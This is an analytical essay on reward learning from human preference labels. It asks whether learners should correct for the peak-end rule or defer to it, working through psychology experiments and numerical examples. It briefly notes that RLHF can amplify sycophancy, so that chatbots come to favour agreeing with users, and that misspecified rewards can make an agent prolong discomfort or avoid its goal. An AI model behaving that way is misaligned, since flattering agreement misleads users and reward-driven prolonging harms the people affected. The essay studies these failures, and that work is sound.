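# Whether reward learning should correct peak-end effects in human labels or defer to them

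## Reward learning, the peak-end rule and the two responses

Reward learning gives a computer program, called the agent, a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, and a second program, the reward learner, uses their judgments to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. The agent then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a tidy table or a comfortable walk.

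When people judge an episode after it is over, they go largely by its most intense moment and how it ended, and hardly at all by how long it lasted. Psychologists call this well-documented pattern the peak-end rule. Designers of a reward learner can treat the pattern as an error in the data and correct for it when estimating what people value, or they can treat it as part of what people value and build it into the agent's goal. The agent can behave in opposite ways depending on which they choose.

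### From choices to a reward

The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on the choices of hired contractors. The contractors, or labellers, read a one- or two-sentence task description and then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from the agent's recent attempts. For each pair, they gave a judgment, called a label, by picking the better clip, calling the two equal, or declining to compare them. Each label took three to five seconds, and between 15 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks.

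A clip is a short stretch of a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions. The reward learner gives every step in the clip a number, at first more or less arbitrary, and adds the numbers up. The sum is the clip's partial return, in the terminology of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. With R(A) for the partial return of clip A, the learner predicts the label by a logistic formula:

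P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If the partial returns are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 4 raises it to 98%. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

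The learner fits the reward by adjusting the step numbers to lower a total that measures how badly the formula predicts the labels. Each label adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice. A choice given a probability of 98% adds about 0.02, and one given 2% adds about 4. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the sum of the current step numbers over its own trajectories. The agent's new attempts supply new clips, and the cycle repeats.

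Labellers judge whole clips, so the learner has to divide each judgment among the clip's steps. How it does so depends on its judgment model, which is its assumption about how the underlying rewards produce a label. The usual judgment model is the formula above applied to partial returns. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the standard formulation, which most methods follow closely.

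*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) explains in an appendix that the assumption, taken literally, means the labeller assesses each step independently and then performs an accurate, unweighted sum. This is a strong claim about people, and the appendix cites the peak-end rule as a reason to doubt it when they watch clips unfold over time. The assumption remains in use partly because it is convenient, since a conventional algorithm can train the agent if the goal is a sum of step rewards.

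Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge clips by partial return, for a reason unrelated to memory. They imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes such a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within its clip, so the car heading for the wall has the higher partial return, yet they suspect that most people would prefer the escape. Their alternative model scores a clip by its regret, roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, and it predicted the human labels they collected better than partial return did. *SP3O* (2026), a method that trains agents on such labels without a separate reward model, also allows for labellers who care about the agent's situation at the end of a clip. A preference for clips with good endings is therefore not by itself evidence of the peak-end rule,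 because the labeller may be sensibly considering what would happen next.

### The peak-end rule and four kinds of utility

As a formula, the rule gives an episode the score

w × peak + (1 − w) × end

where "peak" is the value of the most intense moment, "end" is the value of the last moment, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In a wholly unpleasant episode the peak is the worst moment. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use the plain average, w = ½. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, are looser and allow either a weighted average or the ending alone, which is the case w = 0. What to count as the peak of an episode with both a very good and a very bad moment is less clear, and none of the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review mixed the two.

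The formula has no term for length. This reflects duration neglect, meaning that how long an episode lasts has little or no separate effect on its remembered score. Length can still matter indirectly, since longer episodes will have worse peaks and endings if discomfort rises over time. Under the formula, adding a stretch of milder pain to the end of a painful episode improves its score, and in a well-known cold-water experiment most participants chose to repeat the longer of two immersions. Such choices violate temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a painful stretch never makes an episode better and adding a pleasant one never makes it worse.

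Whether the score is mistaken depends on what it is supposed to measure, and "utility" has several meanings. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish them with the case of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him a shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two toasters.

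His decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in his choices, is the same for both toasters, but his instant utility, how good or bad a moment feels while he lives it, differs. Remembered utility is the overall score a person gives an episode afterwards, and he has nothing to score because of his amnesia. Total utility is instant utility, suitably scaled, added up over the whole episode. Unlike the other three, it is normative, and Kahneman and colleagues derive it from a set of axioms. They restrict it to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already established that experience is what counts.

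Suppose a reward learner receives this man's choices as labels. He uses each toaster about half the time, and the logistic formula yields 50% only when two options have equal reward, so the learner estimates that the shock has no effect on his reward. Observing more breakfasts would not change that estimate. The standard judgment model in effect treats decision utility as a noisy report of total utility. This is badly wrong for the amnesiac, and it is also wrong, though less so, for people with ordinary memories if, as Kahneman and colleagues argue, they generally choose to repeat whichever episode has the highest remembered utility.

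Kahneman and Riis describe the same contrast as one between an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and a remembering self, which evaluates the experience afterwards. Their example is a listener enjoying a long symphony until a scratch on the disc makes a horrible noise near the end. People say that such an ending ruins the whole experience, but Kahneman and Riis reply that it ruins only the memory, since the listener had already had half an hour of pleasure. They still grant that evaluation and memory matter in their own right, partly because people care deeply about the story of their lives.

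### Short and Long

The conflict is easy to compute in a simplified version of the cold-water experiment. Each step in cold water is worth −8, and each step in cool water is worth −4. The episode Short has two cold steps, and the episode Long has the same two cold steps followed by a cool one. The scores use w = ½.

| Episode | Steps | Sum | Worst step | Last step | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
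| Short | cold, cold | −16 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Long | cold, cold, cool | −20 | −8 | −4 | −6 |

Short is better than Long by 4 on the sum, so under the logistic formula a labeller who compares sums picks Short about 98 times in 100. Long is better by 2 on the peak-end score, so a labeller who compares peak-end scores picks Long about 88 times in 100.

Zero here stands for a step that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the sums depend on where it lies. Adding 5 to every step changes the sums to −6 for Short and −5 for Long, which reverses their order. Both peak-end scores rise by 5, so their order stays the same. Real reward learners are not given this zero point. Christiano and colleagues point out that their comparisons leave it undetermined, and they normalize the learned rewards to average zero. That is harmless when every episode has the same length, but not when the question is whether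 to prolong an episode.

### Correct, defer or ignore

Suppose a labeller judges episodes by their peak and end. Let S(A) be the peak-end score of episode A, computed from the step rewards. The logistic formula then gives the chance that the labeller prefers A to B, with S(A) − S(B) in place of R(A) − R(B).

Correction includes the peak-end effect in the judgment model but not in the goal. The learner finds the step rewards whose peak-end scores best explain the labels, and the agent trains to maximise the sum of those rewards. Under deference, the learner can find the same step rewards with the same formula, but the agent trains to maximise S, the score that people give afterwards, so the effect becomes part of the goal. If the fit, with some outside knowledge of where neutral lies, recovers −8 for cold and −4 for cool, an agent choosing between the two episodes will pick Short under correction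 and Long under deference.

Both approaches assign the same probability to every label, so they fit any set of labels equally well, and collecting more labels of the same kind cannot show which is right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person gets from reward to action. Preferring simple explanations does not help much, because each sensible explanation has a comparably simple alternative in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring goals from actions therefore requires a normative assumption that observation alone cannot supply. The peak-end case is less extreme, since both readings of the labels are sensible,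 but it has the same structure. Moment-by-moment ratings would help to establish how cold the water felt, but they would not show whether the agent ought to maximise the sum of those feelings or the memory of them.

Some researchers already favour correction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people hold true preferences which a bias can obscure. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each label is to reflect a bias such as anchoring, and gives the suspect labels less weight. The aim is correction, but giving a label less weight is cruder than decoding it, because a peak-end label still carries information about the worst moment and the last. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), a robotics method for learning from the moments at which people step in to correct a robot,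 is closer to the definition of correction. In one of its two judgment models, which borrows from the peak-end rule, the perceived value of the robot's behaviour rises to a local peak and then falls until the person intervenes.

A third possibility is to ignore the effect. The learner keeps the partial-return formula and applies it to labels that people produced by peak and end. The agent then maximises a sum of estimated rewards, as it does under correction, but the estimates rest on a false assumption about how people produced the labels. In general, the agent maximises neither total utility nor the remembered score, so this approach differs from deference, although it can look similar because the labels are unchanged.

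Chatbots are a partial exception. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's rankings of whole responses, an approach that has since become standard. When a reward model gives each response one overall score, there are no step rewards to add up wrongly, so fitting the labels as they stand amounts to deferring to any peak-end effects in them, whether or not the developers intended it.

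### Labellers who were never in the water

Deference is appealing when the labeller is the person who lived through the episode, as in some reward learning. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), eight people walked on a treadmill in a motorised hip brace. Each person made twelve comparisons, walking for twenty seconds with each of two settings and then stating which they preferred. The researchers kept the trials short partly so that the walkers would not forget the options. These labels come from the walkers' memories of their own physical experience, so an agent that maximises the remembered score at least serves the person who remembers it.

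Most labellers watch the experience they are judging rather than undergo it. Watching does not remove the peak-end effect. In a colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, the physicians seem to have judged their patients' discomfort by its peak and end, much as the patients did. But when the labeller is an onlooker, deference serves the onlooker's impression rather than the memory of the person affected. If an onlooker labels Short and Long, an agent that defers will keep somebody else in cold water for an extra step because the onlooker then has a better impression of the episode. The bather's own memory might also favour Long, but the agent has no label from the bather.

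The contractors in the 2017 experiments watched simulated robots, so no one's comfort was at stake, and the step rewards behind their labels were opinions about how well a robot was moving. The clips lasted only a second or two, so there was probably little for memory to distort. Someone who wants to correct labels like these cannot argue that adding up the step rewards protects an experiencing self from pain. The case for adding them up depends on whether a robot that runs well for longer has done more of what the labeller wanted.

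## How closely human judgments follow the peak and the end

Experiments on the peak-end rule give stronger evidence that people neglect an episode's length than that they give special weight to its peak and end. Someone who judged an episode by the average of its moments would also neglect its length, and in many experiments that average predicts people's judgments about as well as the peak and end do.

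### Films and colonoscopies

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students short films without plots. Six of the test films were pleasant, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as one of an amputation. Each film had a long version, lasting about a minute and a half on average, and a short version made from roughly the first third of the long one. Each student saw the long version of half the films and the short version of the other half. While watching, they moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and after each film they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

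The combined slider readings at the peak and the end correlated with the overall ratings at 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. After allowing for the peak and end, Fredrickson and Kahneman found almost no correlation between the ratings and the films' length (0.06 and −0.02). The students had noticed that some films were longer, but this hardly affected their ratings.

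Viewers rated the long unpleasant films 65 out of 100 for discomfort and the short versions 55, although the long ones ran nearly three times as long. This small gap seems to come from discomfort that grew as the films went on, rather than from length itself. Ratings of a film of waves breaking on a beach violated temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pleasant moments should not make an experience worse overall. The short version averaged 51 for pleasure and the long one 45, although the average slider reading stayed on the pleasant side throughout.

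The films provide less evidence about the peak and end in particular. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose films whose emotional tone changed little, so the most intense moment, the last moment and the average moment were much alike. For the unpleasant films, the peak alone predicted the ratings better than the peak and end together. Fredrickson and Kahneman learned nothing new from the average slider reading for each film. The results are evidence against the idea that people add up their moments, but they don't show whether people average all the moments or use only the peak and the end.

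Pain during a colonoscopy varies a lot from minute to minute. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked patients at a Toronto hospital to report their discomfort every 60 seconds during procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes, and later to rate the total pain. According to the 1997 review by Kahneman and colleagues, this rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the peak and the end, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. The same pattern appeared when the patients ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant experiences, such as stubbing a toe, when they chose between a repeat colonoscopy and a barium enema, and when the researchers asked again a month later.

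### Choosing the longer pain

These correlations do not establish that a better ending causes a better judgment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this by changing the ending of a cold-water trial. The Short and Long example comes from this experiment. In one trial, 32 male students each held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree. Half did the shorter trial first. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

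Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the longer trial. If they had wanted to minimise their pain, none would have chosen it. The students had also rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, which let the researchers check who had felt the water warm up. For 21 students, discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, on average from about 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so their two trials had roughly the same peak and end. The peak-end rule predicts no clear preference in that case, and five of the 11 chose the longer trial.

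Reporting discomfort from moment to moment might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without the reports, and 24 of 37 new participants (65%) chose the longer trial. Across both experiments, about a third of the participants chose the shorter trial. A reward learner can treat these choices as noise around a peak-end judgment, but some of these people may have judged the trials in a different way.

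After choosing, the students in the main experiment compared the two trials. On average, they said the longer one had caused less discomfort overall, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Six thought it had been the shorter one, nine noticed no difference in length, and the remaining 17 knew it had lasted longer. After comparing the lengths, one student muttered that the choice they had made didn't seem to make much sense.

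A review by Kahneman and colleagues describes a similar result that Schreiber and Kahneman obtained with unpleasant noises. Participants heard two sounds, one right after the other, and picked the one they would rather hear again. In one pair, the first sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the second was the same sound followed by four seconds at 66 decibels. Participants tended to choose the longer sound in such pairs, and this did not change over ten choices. The procedure resembles how labels are collected for reward learning, where people compare two short episodes and immediately choose between them. Outside the laboratory, a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients found that adding a milder final minute improved their overall ratings.

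### Judgments by onlookers

The physicians in the Toronto study judged discomfort much as their patients did, with a correlation of 0.67 between their ratings, although they had not seen the patients' ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that the nurses' judgments followed the same pattern, and that the length of the procedure had no bearing on the physicians' or the nurses' judgments. The physicians also said whether they should have used more anaesthetic, and their answers had almost no correlation with the length of the procedure (0.05).

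Onlookers can also follow another person's discomfort as it happens. For 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure, an observer estimated their discomfort every minute. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgments, about the same as the correlation for patients who reported their discomfort live. This suggests that a reward learner could get useful information about individual moments from somebody watching, at least where the experience is as visible as pain. The result does not show how the observer would have judged the whole procedure.

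Varey and Kahneman (1992) asked participants to judge how bad unpleasant experiences had been, using only series of discomfort ratings supposedly given by another person every five minutes. A simple combination of the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variance in their judgments, and length accounted for only 3% more. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it just added five more minutes of discomfort. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6.

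Forgetting does not seem to fully explain duration neglect. Liersch and McKenzie (2008), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, point out that memory played no part in the original demonstration of duration neglect, and they found that presenting the experiences as graphs instead of numbers eliminated the effect. Similarly, most people who see a chart of two patients' discomfort from the colonoscopy study think one patient had the worse experience, but the other, whose pain was much higher at the end, gave the worse rating. People can neglect duration when they combine moments into a single judgment, even if they have nothing to remember, so keeping clips short does not guarantee that labellers will add up what they see.

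Labellers also know in advance that they will have to give a judgment, which might make them attend to length. Fredrickson and Kahneman tested this in a second experiment, in which 96 students watched the same films and then ranked them for a videotape meant to be as pleasant, or as little unpleasant, as possible for most viewers. Half of the students knew about the ranking task before they watched, and the other half ranked the films from memory without warning. The correlation between a film's length and its rank was 0.06 for pleasant films and 0.24 for unpleasant ones in the first group, and 0.11 and 0.12 in the second. Advance notice may have made length count for slightly more in the unpleasant films, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and the effect of length was small in both.

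### Peak and end against the plain average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 effect sizes in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, the broadest summary of this research. They found that the peak and end correlated with overall evaluations at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which accounts for about a third of the variation in people's evaluations. The length of the experience had essentially no effect. The peak and end predicted evaluations better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend did, but only about as well as the plain average of all the moments.

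Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, found the same close relationship in a single large experiment. The 401 participants did continuous mental arithmetic for five to nine blocks of about a minute each. They rated their effort and discomfort after every block, and rated the whole task a few minutes after finishing. Their overall discomfort ratings correlated at 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the end and 0.86 with the average, but only −0.03 with the length of the task. Although the effort question asked for the "total amount", the answers correlated more strongly with the average of the block ratings (0.77) than with their sum (0.58).

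Hsu and colleagues also asked how willing people were to do another such task, which is closer to a choice. Willingness correlated much more weakly with discomfort, at −0.19 for the peak and −0.24 for the end. A rule that predicts ratings well may therefore predict choices less well, and most reward learners are trained on choices.

In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 66 men rated the attractiveness of women in photographs and later rated their overall satisfaction with sequences of those photographs, each shown for 1.3 seconds. The average of the individual ratings predicted satisfaction with a sequence better than the peak-end rule did, although the peak and the end each had some predictive power.

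Peak-end scores and averages usually agree. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, identify two conditions that make them rank experiences alike. First, people differ in how they perceive the same events. A patient who finds every stage of a procedure more painful than other patients do will have a worse average as well as a worse peak and end. Second, impressions persist, so the last moment resembles the ones before it.

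For episodes of equal length, this agreement limits how much the choice between correcting and deferring matters. The sum is then the average multiplied by the number of steps, so the sum and the average rank the episodes the same way. In the table below, each episode has three unpleasant steps, and the scores again give the peak and the end equal weight.

| Episode | Steps | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
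|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −3, −4, −3 | −10 | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Steady | −5, −5, −5 | −15 | −5 | −5 |
| Fading | −8, −8, −1 | −17 | −5.7 | −4.5 |

An agent that can choose any of the three will pick Mild under either approach. If only Steady and Fading are available, it will pick Steady under correction and Fading under deference, because the end of Fading is much better than the rest of it. Among episodes of equal length, the choice between correction and deference matters only when the peak or the end is unrepresentative of the rest.

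When episodes differ in length, a preference for the longer one may not show that endings get special weight, because the average neglects length too. In the earlier example, the steps of Short average −8 and those of Long about −6.7, so a labeller who judged by the average would also prefer Long. The longer of the two sounds also had a less unpleasant average, since the added seconds were quieter than the rest. Preferences for the longer episode are therefore better evidence that people neglect length than that they give endings special weight. The numerical series distinguish averaging from special weight on endings more clearly. Adding 4 to the series 2, 5, 8 only lowers the average from 5 to 4.75, yet people judged the longer series to be much less unpleasant.

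### Where the effect weakens

An ending seems to carry extra weight only if people regard it as an ending. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Some believed the contact would end that day, and others expected to meet again. People's feelings during the final conversation closely matched their evaluation of the whole relationship if they thought the contact was ending, but not at all if they expected to meet again, even though the conversation was just as recent for both groups.

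The peak can lose its influence too. In Carmon and Kahneman's simulated queues, people who joined an unusually short queue felt hopeful for quite a while, even if it moved slowly. When they gave up hope of a quick wait, their mood turned sharply negative, and their overall evaluations reflected only this disappointment.

The peak-end rule fits judgments of whole days less well. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, asked more than 2,400 people in the United States, France and Denmark to report their feelings during each episode of the previous day. The average of these feelings, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how people judged the day. They ignored how the day had ended, but especially bad moments, and occasionally especially good ones, also affected their judgments. These extremes mattered more when people compared days than when they rated a day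 on its own. Labellers usually compare, so extremes may affect their judgments more than the main result implies.

More recently, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed over 131,000 well-being reports that 1,889 people made during their everyday lives. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later judged the period, though this depended on the wording of the question and on whether the researchers defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since the average can be the best single predictor even when the peak and end count for more than their share.

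The effect also weakens with time. *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019) describes research on holidays in which the peak and end predicted people's evaluations the next day and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. This is consistent with the colonoscopy patients, whose judgments still followed the rule after a month. The weakening makes little difference for labellers who judge a clip within seconds of seeing it.

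Strijbosch and colleagues ran their own experiment on an episode that mixed good and bad. Forty students watched a virtual reality film of about 14 minutes from the viewpoint of an android. Two scientists are delighted to have brought the android to life, but one then kills the other and deletes the android's mind. Afterwards the students divided the film into segments and rated how each had made them feel. The most positive segment best predicted the overall rating they gave immediately after the film, explaining 42% of its variance, while the average across all segments explained 29%. For the overall rating they gave a week later, the average across all segments explained 46%, and the average of the most positive segment and the ending explained 29%. The ending alone predicted neither overall rating.

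The experiment was small, and the students rated the film's segments from memory afterward. In a mixed episode, the peak could be either the most positive or the most negative segment, but the peak-end formula did poorly on this film with both. The main analysis used the most positive segment, and the most negative one, alone or combined with the ending, did not significantly predict the overall feeling either.

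Evidence for the peak-end rule is mixed for pleasant and mild episodes. In *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review the conditions under which the rule holds and conclude that its advantage over averaging is greater when episodes are more intense and divide more clearly into parts. They cite a study of meals in which people neglected duration but showed hardly any peak or end effect, and note that duration regains some influence when something draws attention to it. In their own survey of 324 outpatients, ratings of the end of a visit, the visit as a process and its high points correlated almost equally with trust in the physician, at between 0.83 and 0.86. The patients gave no ratings during the visit, so these figures cannot show whether the peak and end outweighed the other moments.

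The peak-end rule can also fit ratings of mild tasks. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had 32 students learn either four or eight words with a phone app. The students rated the session overall, then rated each page while watching a recording of the session. The average of the peak and end ratings correlated with the overall rating at 0.76, compared with 0.31 for the average of all the page ratings. Overall ratings were similar for the longer and shorter tasks, but with 16 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

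In a second experiment, with 56 students, Xie and Li added warm colours and cartoon characters to the page that announced the task was complete, to the final check-in page, or to both. Decorating either page improved the students' overall ratings of how they had felt. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because Xie and Li changed only those moments of the task. It does not show that these pages matter more than others, since they did not decorate any other page.

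### Clips and conversations

None of these experiments collected labels on an agent's behaviour or ratings of chatbot conversations, so applying their results to reward learning is an extrapolation. How reliable it is depends on what the labellers judge.

Judgments of a one- or two-second clip from the middle of a robot's run may not follow both the peak and the end. The last frame is only the point where someone cut the recording, and a labeller who understands this may give it no special weight, like the students who expected another conversation. If both clips in a pair are the same length, neglecting length cannot change the label. A brief stumble might still dominate the judgment, as the worst moment did for the physicians in Toronto.

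Complete conversations with a chatbot have real endings and vary in length, so the labels could be affected if people neglect length when judging them. These conversations are also often mild and mixed, and for such episodes the average has sometimes predicted judgments better than the peak and end. A reward learner that assumed the peak-end formula might then treat an opinion the user formed over the whole conversation as a reaction to the last exchange.

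The pain experiments apply most directly to people judging physical episodes they have just experienced. The exoskeleton users described earlier judged such episodes, and discomfort in the last few steps could have influenced their choices. But each setting lasted twenty seconds, so their labels cannot show whether they would have accepted a longer uncomfortable walk to get a better ending.

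## What a standard reward learner infers from peak-end labels

A standard reward learner assumes that people compare sums of step values. If they actually compare peak-end scores, the learner fits step values whose sums reproduce their labels, and these values can be badly wrong. In the cold-water example, mild pain gets a positive value.

### The inferred value of cool water

Long adds a cool step (−4) to the two cold steps of Short (−8 each), and labellers who compare peak-end scores choose it about 88% of the time. The learner's formula yields 88% only if the partial return of Long is 2 higher than that of Short. The cold steps appear in both episodes and cancel out:

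(2 × cold + cool) − (2 × cold) = cool = +2

The learner therefore infers that a step in cool water is worth +2. Nothing in these labels reveals the mistake, because the formula now predicts them perfectly.

Suppose the learner has inferred the right values for a cold step (−8) and a dry step (0) from other comparisons. The table shows how the learner would value four plans.

| Plan | Inferred sum | True sum | Peak-end score |
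|---|---|---|---|
| Stay dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | −16 | −16 | −8 |
| Long | −14 | −20 | −6 |
| Two cold steps, then ten cool ones | +4 | −56 | −6 |

An agent trained on the inferred reward picks the last plan. It takes the bather through the cold water to reach the cool water, then keeps them there as long as it can. Ignoring the peak-end effect therefore serves neither the experiencing self nor the remembering self, because staying dry is better on both the true sum and the peak-end score. An agent that deferred to the peak-end score would stay dry. Even if it had to start with the two cold steps, it would gain nothing from a second cool step, because the score would stay at −6.

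Real choices produce a milder form of the same error. The formula reproduces the cold-water students' 69% preference for the longer trial if the extra half-minute of discomfort has a reward of about +0.8.

Collecting more labels of this kind would only make the learner more certain of its answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random error in labels, but ordinary training does not remove errors that lean in one direction. In its example, a bias moves the probability of a choice from 50% to 53%, which the formula turns into a reward difference of about 0.12. In the Short and Long example, the peak-end rule moves the probability of choosing Long from 2% to 88%, which shifts the reward difference by 6. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that if labellers favour chatbot responses that agree with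 the user, the learned reward will favour agreement too, even with unlimited data.

Comparing one cool step with one dry step would reveal the problem. Each clip's peak, end and sum are then the same number, so the learner correctly infers −4. If it receives equal numbers of these single-step labels and Short-Long labels, its best single estimate is about −0.2. With three times as many Short-Long labels as single-step labels, the estimate is about +0.7. The inferred value of the water therefore depends on which clips people compared.

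### When the error is small and when it is large

The value of +2 came from comparing episodes of different lengths, which is unusual in reward learning. For example, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests learners on simulated labellers, compares only clips of equal length.

Suppose Short gains a third step, with the hand out of the water. Its worst step is still −8 but its last is now 0, so it scores −4 against −6 for Long. Labellers now choose Short 88% of the time, and the learner infers that a cool step is worth −2. This estimate has the right sign but half the true size, because the last step has only half the weight in the score. An agent with this estimate would take the hand out after the cold steps, but it would still choose three cool steps (true sum −12) over one cold step (−8).

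The estimated reward can leave out mild pain in the middle of a clip. The clips "cold, cool, dry" and "cold, dry, dry" have the same worst step and the same last step, so labellers choose each clip half the time. The learner then infers that cool water is no worse than being dry.

The error is harmless when all clips are the same length and flat, meaning that every step in a clip feels the same. For example, two cool steps have a peak-end score 4 higher than two cold steps. The learner divides this difference between the two steps and infers a gap of 2 per step instead of 4. It shrinks every other gap by the same factor, so the ranking of behaviours does not change.

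Flat clips of different lengths are more misleading. Two cold steps and five cold steps both score −8, so the learner infers that a cold step has zero reward. Real labels might well have this effect. In two experiments on pain, Ariely (1998) found that duration had little impact on later evaluations when the intensity stayed fairly constant, but that it mattered when the intensity changed.

Cutting clips at random points reduces the bias from endings. The same situation comes last in some clips and earlier in others, so any extra weight on the last step roughly averages out over many labels. Random cuts don't help much with peaks, because a mildly unpleasant step is seldom the worst in its clip, wherever the cut falls. The learner will therefore tend to underestimate how unpleasant that step is. *B-Pref* includes a simulated "myopic" labeller that gives each step 10% less weight than the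 one after it. This captures a bias towards endings, but not the extra weight on peaks or the neglect of duration.

When all clips are the same length, the learner also cannot tell whether the agent should continue or stop, because the labels do not determine the zero point of the reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the learner estimates +1 per step instead, the agent will avoid the goal to keep collecting reward. Clips of different lengths would determine the zero point, but peak-end labellers would put it in the wrong place, as they did for cool water.

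In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) used simulated labels to test one remedy, letting clips run past the end of the task with steps worth 0. The dry step added to Short does the same thing, but it works only if labellers count that step as part of the episode. If they think the episode ended when the hand left the water, they will still prefer Long, and the learner will again infer +2.

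The error is therefore most serious when people judge complete episodes of different lengths, the endings differ from what came before, and the agent controls when to stop.

### Results on wrong models of people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had earlier asked more generally how much a wrong model of people distorts the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they studied learners that infer rewards from people's actions rather than from comparisons. They proved that for any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two reward settings. The construction is contrived, because the person departs from the model only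 at the actions that the learner observes.

Their second theorem is more encouraging because it limits the expected squared error in the reward to a constant times the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again.

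Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers moved the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards their actual play.

The theorem offers little reassurance about peak-end labels, because it guarantees a small reward error only if the model error is small. Here the standard model predicts that people will choose Long 2% of the time, when they actually choose it 88% of the time. Peak-end choices also break the formal condition, because once the extra step's value rises above that of the worst earlier step, the extra step no longer sets the peak and its influence on the score suddenly halves. Hong and colleagues also point out that a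 small reward error can have large effects in an unfavourable environment. A reward of +2 for cool water gives the bather one extra unpleasant step if the session ends after three steps, but many more if it has no time limit.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with several known biases and compared learners that accounted for the biases with learners that did not. Learners that assumed people were rational apart from random noise sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Similarly, a learner that began by assuming cool water was slightly unpleasant would have estimated its reward better by ignoring the Short-Long labels.

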